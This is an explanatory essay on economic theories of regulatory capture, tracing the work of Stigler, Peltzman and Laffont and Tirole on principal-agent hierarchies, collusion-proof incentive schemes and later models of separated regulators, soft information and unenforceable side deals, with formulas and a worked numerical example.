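# Formal agency models of regulatory capture: Laffont and Tirole to Dal Bó

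## What is regulatory capture, and why model it as a problem of hidden information?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is made or applied to serve an interest group at the expense of the public. In the textbook case, a legislature sets up an agency to restrain an industry, and the agency ends up protecting that industry, for instance by shutting out new competitors or letting prices stay high. Political scientists and historians were describing such agencies in the 1950s, and economists took up the question in earnest in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, two French economists, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, recast capture as a problem of hidden information, in which a regulator who knows more than the legislature can keep quiet in return for favours. Their model belongs to agency theory, the part of economics about people who must rely on others better informed than themselves.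 The economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the wider literature on capture, including this approach, in 2006.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Economists long explained regulation as a response to market failures. A water company with no competitors can overcharge its customers and a factory can pollute a river, so the government steps in. On this public-interest view, regulators may lack information, but they do the best they can for society with what they have.

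In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new entrants, curbs on substitute products and help in fixing prices. In return they offer votes and resources such as campaign money. Subsidies are often the least attractive of the four, because new firms enter the industry to share them. Stigler used this to explain the American quotas on imported oil, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year. Refiners preferred the quotas to a subsidy that they would have had to split with every new refinery.

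Stigler also looked for the pattern in data on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. This is consistent with railways using regulation to protect themselves from competition. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that states with long hauls may also have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them.

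Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why voters put up with regulation that costs them more than it brings the industry. A cost of $5 billion, spread over the American population of the time, came to roughly $25 a head. Few people will study oil policy or campaign on it to save $25, and anyone who does campaign shares the gain with everyone who didn't. A refiner with millions at stake will do both. For a given issue, the smaller group has more at stake per member and a better chance of organising, so it can beat a far larger group even when the larger group loses more in total than the smaller one gains.

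Taken literally, this is an auction with a single winner. Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that the winner does not take everything. Peltzman's official sets a price *p*, which gives the industry a profit π, and wants the largest possible majority *M*. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises; producers add support as profit rises. The best price for the official satisfies

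(votes gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per dollar on the price) = (votes lost per dollar on the price).

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small price change hardly affects it. An official who cuts the price slightly from that level then loses almost no support from producers, and gains support overall if consumers punish price rises at all. The same reasoning keeps the price above the competitive level as long as producers reward profit. Officials therefore balance several groups, and Peltzman expected regulation to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms.

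### What these models left out

In Stigler's and Peltzman's accounts, officials are free to sell regulatory favors. Neither account explains where that freedom comes from or why the officials' superiors allow it. Stigler came close to the issue in his closing advice, which was that changing the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways and trucking, would require someone to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". This leaves open who would set those rewards and how they would know what the commissioners had done.

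Tirole (1990), in *L'économie politique de la réglementation*, traced the gap to the treatment of information. With full information, voters and courts could control politicians, politicians could control their agencies, and agencies could control their industries, so it is hard to see what influence an interest group could buy. The Chicago models also treated legislators and regulators as one decision-maker, although legislatures create agencies largely to gather information they have no time to gather themselves. And the models took the official's range of choices as given, although a legislature that fears capture can narrow that range in advance. Tirole wanted a theory to explain how.

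A newer line of work, begun in the early 1980s, had the opposite weakness. It modelled in detail what firms know and regulators do not, but assumed that regulators were benevolent. Tirole pointed out that, on this assumption, regulators should run the whole economy, administrative costs aside. There would also be no reason to watch them closely, and rules limiting their discretion would be useless at best. In practice, legislatures monitor agencies and limit their discretion.

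### A buyer who cannot tell

The principal-agent problem joins the two lines. In it, a principal sets the terms of a job and an agent carries it out, but the agent knows things the principal does not.

Suppose a city needs a waterworks and only one firm can build it. The job costs $80 million if the ground is easy and $100 million if it is hard, and only the firm knows which it is. The city cannot find out by asking, because a firm on easy ground would gain by saying the ground is hard. To be sure of getting the waterworks, the city has to offer $100 million, and a firm on easy ground then keeps $20 million. The firm earns this surplus, called an information rent, only because the city cannot tell that the ground is easy.

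The city can shrink the rent by inspecting the firm's bills and reimbursing them in full. The firm then gains nothing from easy ground, but it also has no reason to save money, so costs rise on either kind of ground. Partial reimbursement leaves the firm some rent and some reason to save. If the city reimburses three quarters of the bills, the $20 million advantage of easy ground is worth only $5 million to the firm, and so is every $20 million it might save by working harder. Economists call a contract that reimburses most of the costs low-powered.

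Laffont and Tirole built their 1986 model of regulation around this trade-off. High costs at a regulated firm do not prove that the regulation is bad, according to *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work behind his Nobel prize. A government may accept some waste because the contract that would remove it would give lucky firms large rents at taxpayers' expense.

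The city could hire an inspector who can sometimes establish whether the ground is easy or hard. When the inspector proves that it is easy, the city pays $80 million and the rent disappears. The firm would therefore pay up to $20 million for the inspector's silence. On hard ground it would pay nothing, because there is no rent to protect. The model adds two things the older theories lacked: a reason the inspector has something to sell, which is that the city cannot see what the inspector saw, and a limit on what the firm will pay, which is its rent.

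### Tirole's three-level hierarchy

Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; revised version 1986) studies this situation in general. It has a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom. Only the agent produces anything. The supervisor's only job is to learn about the agent and report to the principal. Examples include shareholder, manager and worker; government, defence department and contractor; and voter, government and regulated firm.

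Mookherjee's (2009) survey, *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that principals need supervisors because their own time and expertise are limited. Tirole illustrates this with a workshop. A worker makes parts with more or less care, and some are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults.

If there are no secret payments, the owner's problem is easy. He pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and he cuts the worker's pay as the engineer reports more faults. The owner then does as well as if he had tested the parts himself, at the cost of one salary.

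The scheme gets the owner this information for one salary, but it fails if the engineer and the worker can make a side contract, a hidden agreement in which the worker rewards the engineer for the report. Tirole assumed that the engineer can always understate the faults but cannot overstate them, because the worker would demand proof. If the owner pays more for a low count, the engineer reports a low count whatever the sample contained, the two share the money, and the worker takes no care. If the owner pays more for a high count, the worker still has no reason to take care, because carelessness produces the faults they need. No schedule of payments makes care worthwhile to the pair, so the report is worthless and the owner should not hire an engineer.

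Tirole presented this as an extreme case. An owner who later sees some result linked to quality, such as customers' returns, can recover part of the loss by tying the engineer's pay to that result. If the result is in money and the supervisor does not mind risk, the principal can eliminate the loss by letting the supervisor keep whatever the agent earns in exchange for a fixed sum, but few inspectors or civil servants could bear that risk.

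Side contracts seldom involve cash, because cash leaves evidence. Instead, workers spare a foreman trouble, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. The principal may see the favour but be unable to act on it, since the contractor can say that it hired the official for talent. Courts will not enforce such bargains, so they depend on repeated dealings, habit or a sense of honour. Tirole described his evidence that they matter as casual. It consisted of studies of French workshops where foremen sided with their workers, accounts of American weapons procurement, and everyday observation. This evidence makes the mechanism believable but does not show how common it is.

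Tirole gave two reasons why a supervisor would side with the agent rather than with the principal, who pays the supervisor's wages. First, the agent usually knows what the supervisor found and so can check that the supervisor kept their bargain, while the principal would need years of reports to judge the supervisor's loyalty. Second, people at the top of an organisation tend to move on sooner than people at the bottom, so the supervisor's relationship with the agent tends to last longer. Tirole thought only the first reason applies to public firms, because officials do not have a longer relationship with the firm than with the public, but the public knows far less than either the officials or the firm.

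### What the principal can do

A principal who foresees collusion can design around it, and Tirole read several familiar features of organisations as attempts to do so:

- **Outsiders and rotation.** Auditors, consultants and officials who change posts have little time to build up an exchange of favours. They also see less, and someone has to watch them in turn.
- **Bans on transfers.** The law can forbid payments from agent to supervisor. Friendship, future jobs and a quiet life are harder to forbid.
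- **Limited rewards.** A supervisor who divides a fixed sum among several agents cannot be generous to all of them at once, so the agents as a group have nothing to buy. Favouritism towards a few remains possible.
- **Impersonal rules.** A foreman who may never grant leave has no leave to trade. The price is that the foreman's knowledge of who deserves it goes to waste.

The last of these gives an unflattering but rational account of bureaucracy, in which organizations accept red tape to keep middle managers honest. Later theorists have disputed this. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) presents a model in which giving middle managers more freedom to decide prevents collusion and raises productivity.

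These responses also make collusion hard to observe. If the principal has chosen a collusion-proof scheme, which sets rewards so that no side contract is worth making, an investigator would find no bribes and might conclude that there was no problem. The damage would come from the weak incentives and rigid rules that the principal adopted to prevent bribes. The would-be colluders may not be any better off, since a principal who expects them to collude will set their pay accordingly.

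### From hierarchy to regulation

The 1985 paper already touched on regulation. Tirole suggested that officials and public firms might collude against consumers. Officials would tolerate slack, and in return the firms would provide votes, industrial peace and later employment. He hoped further work would ground the capture theory of regulation in agency theory.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, combined the hierarchy with their own model of the regulated firm. The agent became a monopoly that knows its own costs, the supervisor a regulatory agency, and the principal Congress. Like the waterworks inspector, the agency looks for evidence that the firm has low costs, whereas the workshop supervisor watched for carelessness. Congress can cut an agency's budget, change its powers or abolish it, and in the model it dictates policy. But it lacks the time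 and expertise to study the industry, so it depends on the agency for the information it needs to set policy.

Laffont and Tirole also assumed that Congress wants only the public good. They called this an oversimplification, since interest groups also try to influence legislators, but defended it as a way to study the agency first. They published the finished model three years later in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991).

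## How does Laffont and Tirole's 1991 model work, and what does it predict?

The description below follows Laffont and Tirole's working paper of October 1988, which sets out the full model with proofs. The abstract of the 1991 article lists the same main results. In the model, Congress responds to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups stand to gain from the agency's decisions. It gives regulated firms weaker incentives to cut costs, and it may make them charge all customers the same price. Groups that gain when Congress is badly informed have more power than groups that gain when it is well informed.

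### The parties and the order of moves

The firm is a monopoly that produces a quantity q at a total cost of

C = (β − e)q.

β stands for the firm's technology and e for its managers' effort to save money, so each unit costs β − e. The technology is efficient with probability ν and otherwise inefficient, which raises β by Δβ. Effort costs the managers ψ(e), measured in dollars, and each additional unit of effort costs them more than the last. Congress pays the firm's costs, takes its revenue and pays it a fee. The firm's rent is this fee minus ψ(e), and the firm will not operate if the rent is negative. Congress observes total cost C and output q but neither β nor e, so it cannot tell an efficient firm whose managers make little effort from an inefficient one whose managers work hard.

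The agency investigates the firm's technology and finds proof of the firm's type with probability p. Otherwise it finds nothing. The proof is hard information, meaning the agency can show it to Congress or hide it but cannot forge it. The firm knows what the agency has found. The model takes p as fixed by the agency's budget and leaves out the agency's choice of how hard to look.

Congress gives equal weight to the gains of consumers, the firm and the agency. Because taxes distort the economy, each dollar Congress raises costs the public 1 + λ dollars. A dollar of rent therefore gives its recipient $1 but costs taxpayers 1 + λ dollars. Congress dislikes leaving rents because of this net loss of λ, which Laffont and Tirole put at about 0.3 for the United States.

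The firm can try to win the agency over with favours, such as later jobs, silence about the agency's mistakes, or campaign money for legislators who have influence over the agency. These favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the agency, because an official would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price, and may feel uneasy about accepting either. To give the agency a benefit worth $1, the firm has to spend 1 + λ_f dollars, where λ_f is the transfer cost.

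Events unfold in this order:

1. The firm learns its technology and the agency learns the result of its search.
2. Congress announces how it will pay both of them, depending on cost, output and the agency's report.
3. The agency can make a side contract with the firm or with another group.
4. The agency reports, and the firm chooses its effort and price.
5. Congress pays what it announced.

### The efficient firm's rent

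If Congress knew the technology, it would pay the managers a fee of exactly ψ(e), their disutility of effort, and leave them no rent. It would ask for more effort until the added disutility equaled the added savings. Each unit of effort lowers the cost of each of the q units by a dollar, so this happens where ψ'(e) = q.

Now suppose the agency has found nothing. Congress must offer terms that an inefficient firm will accept, which means a fee of ψ(e) for bringing the unit cost down to some target. An efficient firm can reach the same target with less effort, e − Δβ, and collect the same fee. By passing itself off as inefficient it would keep

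Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

Congress has to leave an efficient firm at least this much rent, or the firm will pretend to be inefficient. The e in this formula is the effort that Congress asks of an *inefficient* firm. The more it asks, the larger the rent, because the effort an efficient firm avoids by pretending is the most burdensome part. So even without collusion, Congress asks an inefficient firm for less effort than it would with full information. It has no reason to change what it asks of an efficient one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compared this to James Mirrlees's theory of income tax, in which taxing the marginal earnings of less able workers helps the government collect more from the most able.

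### What it takes to stop a bribe

As with the waterworks inspector, the firm will pay only to hide proof that it is efficient, because disclosure would cut its rent from Φ(e) to zero. The firm's stake is therefore Φ(e).

A firm willing to spend Φ(e) can give the agency a benefit of at most Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f). Congress can outbid it by paying the agency at least that much for the proof, on top of its normal income:

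(1 + λ_f) × (agency's reward for revealing an efficient firm) ≥ Φ(e).

Congress pays no more than it must, so the two sides are equal under the best scheme. It pays nothing extra for any other report.

### Why Congress also weakens the firm's incentives

The reward comes out of taxes, and it rises with Φ(e). Congress can make it smaller by lowering e, at the price of higher costs when the firm turns out to be inefficient. Asking for slightly more effort has three effects:

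- With probability (1 − p)(1 − ν), the agency finds nothing and the firm is inefficient. The extra effort then yields a net saving of q − ψ'(e), and each dollar saved is worth 1 + λ.
- With probability (1 − p)ν, the agency finds nothing and the firm is efficient. Its rent grows by Φ'(e), and each dollar of rent costs society λ.
- With probability pν, the agency has proof that the firm is efficient. Its reward grows by Φ'(e)/(1 + λ_f), again at a cost of λ per dollar.

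At the best e the gain equals the two losses, which gives

ψ'(e) = q − [λ/(1+λ)] · [ν/(1−ν)] · Φ'(e) · [1 + p/((1−p)(1+λ_f))].

If favours were impossibly expensive, the last bracket would equal 1 and the formula would describe regulation without collusion. The fraction inside that bracket, which represents the effect of the threat of collusion, is larger when favours are cheap. It is also larger when the agency often finds proof, because Congress then pays the reward more often and has more reason to keep it small.

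Less effort goes with a lower-powered contract and a higher price. Congress sets the price above the cost of an extra unit because revenue from sales reduces the need for taxes. The margin, as a share of the price, is λ/(1 + λ) divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). With λ = 0.3 and an elasticity of 2, the margin is about 11.5%. Collusion does not change this rule, but it raises the unit cost to which the rule applies.

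The case for weak incentives depends on what the agency does. In the 1990 lecture, Tirole pointed out that an agency might instead measure the firm's costs after the fact. A firm on full reimbursement would then pay the agency to overstate its costs, while a firm on a fixed price would gain nothing from this. Strong incentives can therefore help prevent collusion with an agency of this kind.

### A worked illustration

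To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the firm carries out a single project, so q = 1, and let ψ(e) = e²/2, Δβ = 0.5, ν = p = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, with money in millions of dollars. Then ψ'(e) = e, the rent is Φ(e) = 0.5e − 0.125, and Φ'(e) = 0.5.

| Situation | Effort asked of an inefficient firm (e) | Efficient firm's rent if the agency finds nothing | Agency's reward for proving efficiency |
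|---|---|---|---|
| Congress knows the technology | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No collusion possible | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Favours are wasteful (λ_f = 0.5) | 0.808 | 0.279 | 0.186 |
| Favours are as good as cash (λ_f = 0) | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

In the second row, the formula gives e = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.885. Effort of 0.885 costs an inefficient firm's managers 0.391. An efficient firm needs effort of only 0.385, which costs 0.074, and it keeps the difference of 0.317.

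If the firm can offer favours at λ_f = 0.5, Congress would have to pay the agency 0.317/1.5 = 0.212 for proof to keep asking for effort of e = 0.885. Congress instead lowers e to 0.808, which reduces the reward to 0.186. To induce this lower effort, the contract makes the firm bear 80.8 cents of each extra dollar of cost instead of 88.5, so it moves towards reimbursement. With these numbers, lowering e only slightly reduces society's expected loss from the threat of collusion, from 0.0159 with the reward alone to 0.0149.

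The firm's rent falls from 0.317 to 0.279 to 0.260 as its favours become more effective. Congress anticipates collusion and reduces the stake in advance, so the firm is worse off for being able to collude and would gain from a law that made its favours harder to give.

### When several groups can organise

Laffont and Tirole count a group as powerful if its ability to influence the agency changes the regulation. In older theories, a group's power depended on how much it had at stake and how easily it could organise. In this model, it also depends on what the group wants from the agency, because the agency can only hide evidence.

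Suppose that production pollutes, and that the people living nearby neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support it. These residents, whom the paper calls environmentalists, want less output. If the agency discloses proof that the firm is inefficient, Congress can ask the firm for full effort, which lowers the unit cost and raises output. The residents will therefore pay the agency to hide the proof, even though the firm itself is indifferent, so Congress has to reward the agency for disclosing this proof too.

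Congress again reduces the stake. It allows less output than it otherwise would when it knows that the firm is inefficient, and more when it has no report, so that the environmentalists gain less from silence. But when more units are produced, cutting the cost of each one saves more in total, so Congress asks an inefficient firm for more effort when there is no report. That increases an efficient firm's rent, so an efficient firm earns more when the environmentalists are better organised. Both the firm and the environmentalists do better when Congress has no report, even though they want different things.

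Buyers of the product want more output, but hiding evidence never raises it. Output falls if the agency conceals that a firm is inefficient and stays the same if it conceals that the firm is efficient. Buyers therefore have nothing to bribe the agency for, and regulation is the same whether or not they organise. The agency also cannot credibly extort money from them by threatening to hide evidence, because it would lose its reward by carrying out the threat. The exception is an agency that handles enough cases to build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

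In the model, the same group can have power on one issue and none on another. If the regulated project is a filter that removes pollution, environmentalists want more of it and so want Congress to be well informed, which leaves them with no power. The model therefore differs from Stigler's auction, in which the highest bidder wins. It also differs from the idea that opposing lobbies cancel out, because a polluting industry and its environmentalist critics can push regulation in the same direction.

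The finding that strong environmentalists help the firm holds only if society cannot do without the product. If it can, Congress can let the firm produce only at the efficient firm's cost. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, because an inefficient firm would be shut down. The firm earns no rent, so there is nothing to collude over, but the public loses the product whenever costs are high. Each group that learns to organise makes it more expensive to keep an inefficient firm running, so pressure from environmentalists may lead Congress to choose the shutdown policy, which eliminates the firm's rent.

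### One price for everyone

Laffont and Tirole used a variant of the model to explain why regulated firms often charge all their customers the same price. Two groups of customers have the same demand, but one is cheaper to serve. The firm knows which group that is, but Congress has to rely on what the firm reports. This variant has no agency, and customers make their deals directly with the firm.

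Ideally the group that is cheaper to serve would pay less. The other group would then gain by paying the firm to misreport which group is cheaper. Lying makes the firm work harder, because it must meet a cost target based on the wrong customers. If the two groups cost nearly the same to serve, however, the lie takes almost no extra effort, and any difference in price makes it worthwhile. Congress then does best to set one price, which removes the incentive to lie, although the cheaper group ends up subsidising the other. If the difference in cost is large enough, lying takes so much extra effort that Congress can set separate prices without worrying about collusion.

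### Why no bribes occur

In the main model, the best scheme for Congress never leads to a bribe. Suppose the agency hides proof in return for a favour that costs the firm $1.50 and is worth $1 to the agency. Congress could pay the agency $1 to reveal the proof and cut the firm's fee by $1.50. Neither the agency nor the firm would be worse off, and taxpayers would save 50 cents. Congress can save money this way whenever a bribe costs the firm more than it is worth to the agency.

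For the environmentalists, the argument must further assume that private favours are more wasteful than taxes, because Congress pays the group no fee that it could cut. Laffont and Tirole thought this reasonable for developed economies, where λ is fairly small. If taxes were more wasteful, Congress might do better to let the group pay the agency. The argument also relies on hard information. With soft information, the best scheme can include bribes.

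Tirole described another way bribes can arise, in which some agencies are honest and Congress cannot tell which. If corrupt agencies are rare, Congress spends less by paying every agency a flat salary and tolerating an occasional bribe than by rewarding all of them for proof that most would reveal anyway. The firm's incentives are still weaker than if every agency were honest.

Where the scheme prevents bribes, the threat of capture affects only the rules, as in Tirole's hierarchy. Contracts reimburse more of the firm's costs, agencies earn something for damaging evidence, and their reports have less influence on prices and output. None of these features proves a threat of capture, because ordinary uncertainty about costs also weakens incentives. In the illustration, a Congress that feared no collusion but put the chance of an efficient firm at 62.5%, instead of 50%, would also ask for effort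 of 0.808.

### A Congress that wants only the public good

Besides wanting to study the agency first, Laffont and Tirole gave two more reasons for assuming a benevolent Congress. First, the names can stand for other bodies. If a regulator and the congressional committee that oversees it have joined forces, the two together could be the "agency" and the rest of the legislature could be "Congress". Second, the method also works for a Congress with different aims, as long as it is trying to control the agency.

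The assumption leaves some familiar rules unexplained. For example, many regulators are not allowed to subsidize the firms they oversee. Such a ban makes sense only if those who would pay the subsidies might misuse them, a case Laffont and Tirole took up in a companion paper on regulatory institutions.

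## What changes when the assumptions change, and which safeguards follow?

When Laffont and Tirole wrote their 1990 companion paper, American regulators could not pay electricity and telephone companies, while French regulators could. To explain this difference, they dropped the assumption that policymakers can be trusted. Later models changed the assumptions that there is a single regulator, that it can prove what it reports, and that the parties to a secret deal will keep it.

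### Forbidding payments to the firm

In the companion paper, "founding fathers" write a constitution for an agency that will both investigate the firm and set its price. They want the public good but cannot describe future technologies, so they can only tell the agency to maximise social welfare and decide which tools it may use.

The firm has a fixed cost, such as the cost of a network, and a known cost for each unit it sells. The fixed cost is low with probability ν and otherwise high. The agency knows the fixed cost, but this information is soft, so the agency can report a high cost when the true cost is low. The firm then collects payment for effort that its managers never make. This gain is the firm's stake, Δ_f, and the agency can get a benefit of up to Δ_f/(1 + λ_f) for lying.

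If the agency may pay the firm, it bases the price on the cost of an extra unit and covers any shortfall from taxes. Exaggerating the fixed cost then takes more money from taxpayers but leaves the price unchanged. Consumers have no reason to investigate, and taxpayers are too scattered to do so. The agency therefore overstates the fixed cost whenever it is low.

If the constitution forbids payments to the firm, the price has to cover all the firm's costs, and the same lie raises the price. Consumers can now spend E to find the true cost and prove it in court. The court then corrects the price, which gains consumers Δ_c. If they expose the agency, it loses its official income, s.

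This is an inspection game, like the one between drivers and traffic police. If consumers always searched, an agency with an income to lose would never lie, and searching would be a waste. If they never searched, it would always lie. In equilibrium both sides act unpredictably, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Laffont and Tirole give the probability that the agency lies when the cost is low as

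x = E/(νΔ_c).

Halving the cost of a search therefore halves the cheating. (The formula does not adjust the odds for the fact that consumers search only after a report of high cost. With that adjustment, x = (1 − ν)E/[ν(Δ_c − E)], which also falls as searching becomes cheaper.)

The probability y that consumers search after such a report has to make the agency indifferent. Lying gains it the bribe if nobody searches and loses it s if somebody does, so

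(1 − y) × Δ_f/(1 + λ_f) = y × s, which gives y = Δ_f/(Δ_f + s(1 + λ_f)).

Suppose the stake is $3 million and λ_f is 0.5, so the bribe is worth $2 million to the agency. If the agency's income is $2 million, consumers search half the time. If its income is $6 million, they search a quarter of the time, because the agency has more to lose. Higher pay does not make lies rarer, since x depends only on the consumers' costs and gains. It reduces searching, but it requires more taxes and lets more lies go undetected. Laffont and Tirole found extra pay worthwhile only when searching is expensive enough, and less worthwhile as taxes become more costly to society.

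Under the ban, customers pay for the network through the price of each unit, so they buy too little. If the fixed cost is nearly certain, lies can do little damage and full discretion is better. The ban can be better when searches are cheap, which makes lying rare under the ban, and favours are wasteful, which makes the constant lying under full discretion more damaging. The result about favours is less robust because it can reverse if public auditors also watch the agency or if the uncertainty concerns the cost of each unit.

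Laffont and Tirole suggested that better-organised consumers might help explain why the United States had the ban and France did not, but did not test this. They said they were explaining such bans, not recommending them. In one of their examples, where customers buy the same amount at any price they can afford and taxes do almost no harm, an unregulated monopoly does better than either kind of regulation.

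Governments can also pay part of consumers' search costs. This reduces cheating, but is worthwhile only if taxes are not too distorting. Rewarding public auditors instead is difficult because the reward must be specified in advance. A fixed prize for exposing an agency would pay as much for finding a minor purchasing error as for finding inflated prices, whereas consumers gain more from exposing larger abuses.

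Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010) point out in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation* that consumer groups can be captured too. They cite Holburn and Spiller's study of American electricity regulation, in which official consumer advocates helped only industrial customers and not households, who find it hardest to organise.

### Splitting the work between regulators

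A single agency knows everything the government could learn about the firm, so it can choose what to hide in exchange for bribes. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing the monitoring among several non-benevolent regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent.

Suppose one regulator studies a firm's fuel costs and another studies its staffing. Hiding the fuel evidence is worth $6 million to the firm if the staffing regulator has found nothing, but only $2 million if that regulator is about to report evidence, because there is then less rent left to protect. The fuel regulator doesn't know which is the case. The firm will always agree to pay it $2 million but may refuse to pay $6 million. When regulators ask only for the safe amount, the government can outbid the firm with a reward based on $2 million. A single regulator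 handling both tasks would know when its silence was worth $6 million, so the government would have to base its reward on that amount.

Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only offers that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for more, and the saving would shrink.

Estache and Wren-Lewis describe the mechanism differently, with each regulator knowing what the other has found. If both have evidence, each expects the other to report it, so neither can sell its silence. Collusion remains a threat only when just one regulator has evidence. They attribute to Estache and Martimort the argument that separation also helps when regulators do not know each other's findings, because a partly informed regulator can extract less from the firm.

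Shleifer and Vishny had reached the opposite conclusion in 1993, arguing that several corrupt officials can do more harm than one because each demands bribes without regard to the effect on the others. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, replied that this overlooks the government's response. A government that expects collusion can design rewards that exploit the regulators' lack of coordination.

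Aubert and Laffont thought the main weakness of the case for separation was that regulators might collude with each other. If they collude perfectly, they act as one regulator and the benefit of separation disappears. The government can make collusion harder by giving them different information. It should be wary of having them supervise each other, because they can then trade leniency directly.

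Separation also has practical drawbacks, such as the need for extra staff and poorer coordination between related industries like gas and electricity. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, found that the conditions that make separation more valuable in poorer countries also make it more expensive to put in place.

Aubert and Laffont suggested that Congress may have created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 partly so that it and the Department of Justice, which also enforced competition law, would limit each other's discretion. The official reason was the department's workload, but a new bureau inside the department could have dealt with that. Their suggestion is an interpretation of Congress's motives, and when Estache and Wren-Lewis reviewed the evidence in 2010, they knew of no study that had tested whether more regulators mean less capture.

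### When the regulator has only an opinion

In the 1991 model, the agency can prove that a firm is efficient. Regulators often have only a judgement, for example that a company could probably run its plants more cheaply. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) examines what a supervisor with only this kind of information is worth. The supervisor receives a signal that the firm is probably efficient or probably inefficient. The firm also sees the signal, but only the firm knows its true cost.

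If the supervisor and the agent don't collude, the principal can learn the signal without paying for it by asking both and punishing them if their answers differ. If they collude and share all their information, they agree on whichever answer earns them more. The principal then does best to ignore the report, so the supervisor is of no use.

The supervisor becomes useful again if the firm keeps its true cost secret from the supervisor as well. Suppose the signal is "probably efficient". A principal who learns this will ask for less output from a firm that claims high costs, so that an efficient firm gains less by making the claim falsely. The firm would therefore like the supervisor to report "probably inefficient". Its stake is

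Δθ × (q₂ − q₁),

where Δθ is the difference in unit cost between the two types of firm. The principal asks a high-cost firm for output q₁ after the report "probably efficient" and q₂ after the report "probably inefficient".

The principal can respond by making the supervisor bet on the report. Suppose the stake is $1 million, the most that the firm would pay for a false report, and two out of three firms with the signal "probably efficient" are efficient. A supervisor who reports this signal receives $1 million if the firm's later choice of contract shows that it is efficient, and pays $2 million if the choice shows that the firm is inefficient. On average the bet costs the principal nothing.

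The supervisor could avoid the $2 million loss by agreeing to change the report whenever the firm claims high costs. But this makes the claim more attractive to an efficient firm, so the supervisor has to leave that firm $1 million more to get the truth from it. The expected cost, two thirds of $1 million, equals the expected saving, one third of $2 million, so the supervisor gains nothing by colluding.

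If the supervisor is risk-neutral, the principal does as well as if it had seen the signal itself. A risk-averse supervisor needs extra pay to accept the bet. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that the principal then brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, which shrinks the stake and the bet but also makes less use of the report. As the supervisor's risk aversion grows without limit, the report loses all its value.

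More accurate information does not always help. A signal that is no better than chance is worthless, but so is a perfect one, because a supervisor who knows the firm's cost exactly can take all its rent, and the two then act as one party. Intermediate accuracy is best, so a government that relies on soft information has a reason to want inspectors who understand an industry but don't know everything about the firm they inspect.

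The principal can also delegate to the supervisor, paying it a single sum and letting it write the firm's contract. This does exactly as well as the best scheme in which the principal deals with both and prevents collusion. Dealing directly with the firm lets the principal improve what the firm gets if it refuses a side contract, but doing so makes the bargain between the supervisor and the firm more efficient. Both the principal and a self-interested supervisor want to leave the firm as little as it will accept.

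This equivalence relies on side contracts that hold perfectly. If they are unreliable, or if supervisors are honest often enough, the principal should keep control of the firm's contract. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also noted that Celik (2001) assumed a different pattern of information and found that central control could do strictly better.

### Deals that no court will enforce

Most of these models treat a side contract as binding even though it is illegal. Fiocco and Gilli state this assumption openly in *Bargaining and collusion in a regulatory relationship* and, like Tirole, justify it by reputation or honour. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues adopt it to find the most that colluders could achieve.

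A bargain between the firm and the agency is hard to enforce because one side has to act first. If the firm grants the favour first, the agency can accept it and report the evidence anyway. If the agency hides the evidence first, the firm can withhold the favour, and the agency cannot sue without admitting its part in the deal. The bargain is credible only if each side expects to lose something by breaking it, usually the profit from future deals.

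Estache and Wren-Lewis explain how Martimort added this to the 1991 model in 1999. The threat of capture grows with how often the firm and the regulator deal with each other and how long they expect to keep doing so. Shorter terms for regulators should therefore reduce the threat. They should also make favours more expensive, because a firm can hide many small favours over ten years more easily than one large favour in a single year.

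The evidence does not clearly support this safeguard. Leaver (2009), whose study Estache and Wren-Lewis discuss, found that American electricity prices were lower where regulators served *longer* terms. She argues that officials near the end of a term avoid challenging a firm that could damage their reputation. A ban on hidden payments may also leave firms able to make a more credible promise, that of a future job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer to offer future jobs because everyone can see whether it rewards lenient regulators.

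### Capture without a deal

*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models capture without a promise. The regulator can spend m dollars to produce a study of the firm's costs, or accept a less accurate study that the firm offers for free. The government can see that it has received a study but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator m dollars for delivering either one.

The regulator forwards the firm's study and keeps the m dollars. The firm gains because a less accurate study leaves it a larger information rent. Neither has to promise the other anything, and there is no bribe for an investigator to find.

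The firm offers its study only because the regulator might otherwise produce a better one. If the government paid less than m, the regulator would have no reason to do research, and the firm would prefer to reveal nothing. The government therefore has to pay for research that the regulator does not do, to keep the threat of it credible.

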